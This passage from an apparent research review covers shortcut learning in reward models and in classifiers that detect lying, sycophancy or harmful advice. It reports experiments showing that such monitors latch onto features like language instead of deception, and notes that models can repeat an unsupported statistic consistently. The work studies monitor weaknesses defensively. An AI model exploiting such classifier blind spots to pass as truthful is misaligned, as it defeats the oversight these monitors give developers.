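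*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases instead. It takes 50 pairs of answers, proposes reasons for the reward model's choices, and edits the answers to check that each reason changes the score. It keeps a reason only if the reward model's choice differed from the human preference. This finds errors that people don't share, but it would miss a bias toward long answers that the raters and the reward model share.

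Another approach is to list what makes an answer good. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, prompt a language model to name qualities such as factual accuracy, then create pairs of answers that differ in one quality at a time. They add pairs that differ mainly in other respects and label them as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards answers from which a model can infer the prompt's intent. This improved accuracy by 3.6% over an ordinary reward model. Neither method needs a list of shortcuts, but the first depends on which qualities the language model names, and the second could still reward a fluent, relevant answer that is false.

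Some features should matter for certain requests and not for others. Suppose 80% of requests call for a long answer and 20% for a short one, and half the answers to each kind are long. A perfect reward model that gives 1 for the right length and 0 for the wrong one would give long answers an average of 0.8 and short ones 0.2. An overall independence penalty would penalize this difference as a bias and push the model to ignore what the user asked for.

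Demir and colleagues dealt with this by applying their objectives only to the invariant pairs and training on the dependent ones as usual. The judges rated answers to dependent prompts about as highly as the starting model's, whereas standard training lowered the ratings. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as under standard training, and models trained with the transformed objective got fewer questions right when a difference was called for. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also involve moral judgements on which people may disagree.

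### Which feature a safety classifier learns

Developers also train classifiers to detect lying, sycophancy or harmful advice in a language model's output. An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, shows how such a classifier can come to rely on a shortcut. The experimenters trained a classifier to distinguish computer code with Spanish text from English prose, with nothing to indicate which difference mattered. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language, regardless of whether they were code.

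The experimenters compared 37 features in 663 pairs, using training data that couldn't show which feature was wanted. They gave each feature a single strength, much like a chess rating. Ratings calculated without a given pair still predicted which of its two features the trained model would follow in 92% of cases, and in 97% of cases for probes.

Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier for lies could therefore learn almost any other difference between the lies and the truthful texts it was trained on. If one procedure generated all the lies and another all the truthful texts, the classifier might learn to recognise the procedure and miss lies that the model told in normal use. Reward models followed the same ranking of features when they were trained on answers in which quality and style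 coincided.

Counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Adding one of the two missing combinations let the classifier handle the other in 69% of cases. This mostly failed when the wanted feature was much weaker, as lying often was. Naming the wanted feature in the prompt usually helped a fine-tuned model but hardly affected a probe. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning picked up the safety features more easily, especially harmfulness. A language model wrote the passages and the experimenters only spot-checked them, so the general pattern is more certain than the exact ranking.

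### Testing invariance when the model answers

The methods so far try to build invariance in during training. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, proposes testing for it each time a language model answers. A model trained to predict text learns what people often write, and a false statement repeated often enough becomes probable. Lopez-Paz argues that a better sign of truth is that a claim holds up when the circumstances change, and treats the context of a question as the environment:

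1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives. For a set of symptoms, it might answer as three different medical specialists.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and give that as the answer. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

Developers could then train the model on the common answer. Self-consistency, an existing technique, also samples several answers, but it keeps the context fixed and takes a majority vote.

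Lopez-Paz, a co-author of IRM, accepts that there was limited evidence that IRM outperforms ordinary training. He suggests that language models may do better because a label reveals little about how a classifier reached it, while a written chain of reasoning can expose the shortcut. For example, a model might write that it sees water and therefore thinks the bird is a waterbird. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model decided, which he notes is not guaranteed.

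The paper contains no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the procedure makes answers more accurate. Someone has to choose the perspectives, and if the model does, it may omit the one that would expose its mistake. Comparing too many perspectives could leave only a vague common answer. The perspectives also aren't independent sources, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges, because errors that run through the training data will appear in all of them.

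The answers published by Demir and colleagues show both the promise and this last problem. The two savings answers share their advice on budgets, automatic transfers and an emergency fund, so keeping only the shared part would remove most of the material about race. But when their model described the job of a male and then a female change-management executive, both answers credited McKinsey with a finding that women or gender diversity make change at least 20% more successful, though they gave different years for it. Agreement between the answers doesn't make the figure true, and checking it would require a source outside the model. A useful first experiment would compare the procedure with self-consistency, using the same number of answers, on questions where a known shortcut points to the wrong answer.
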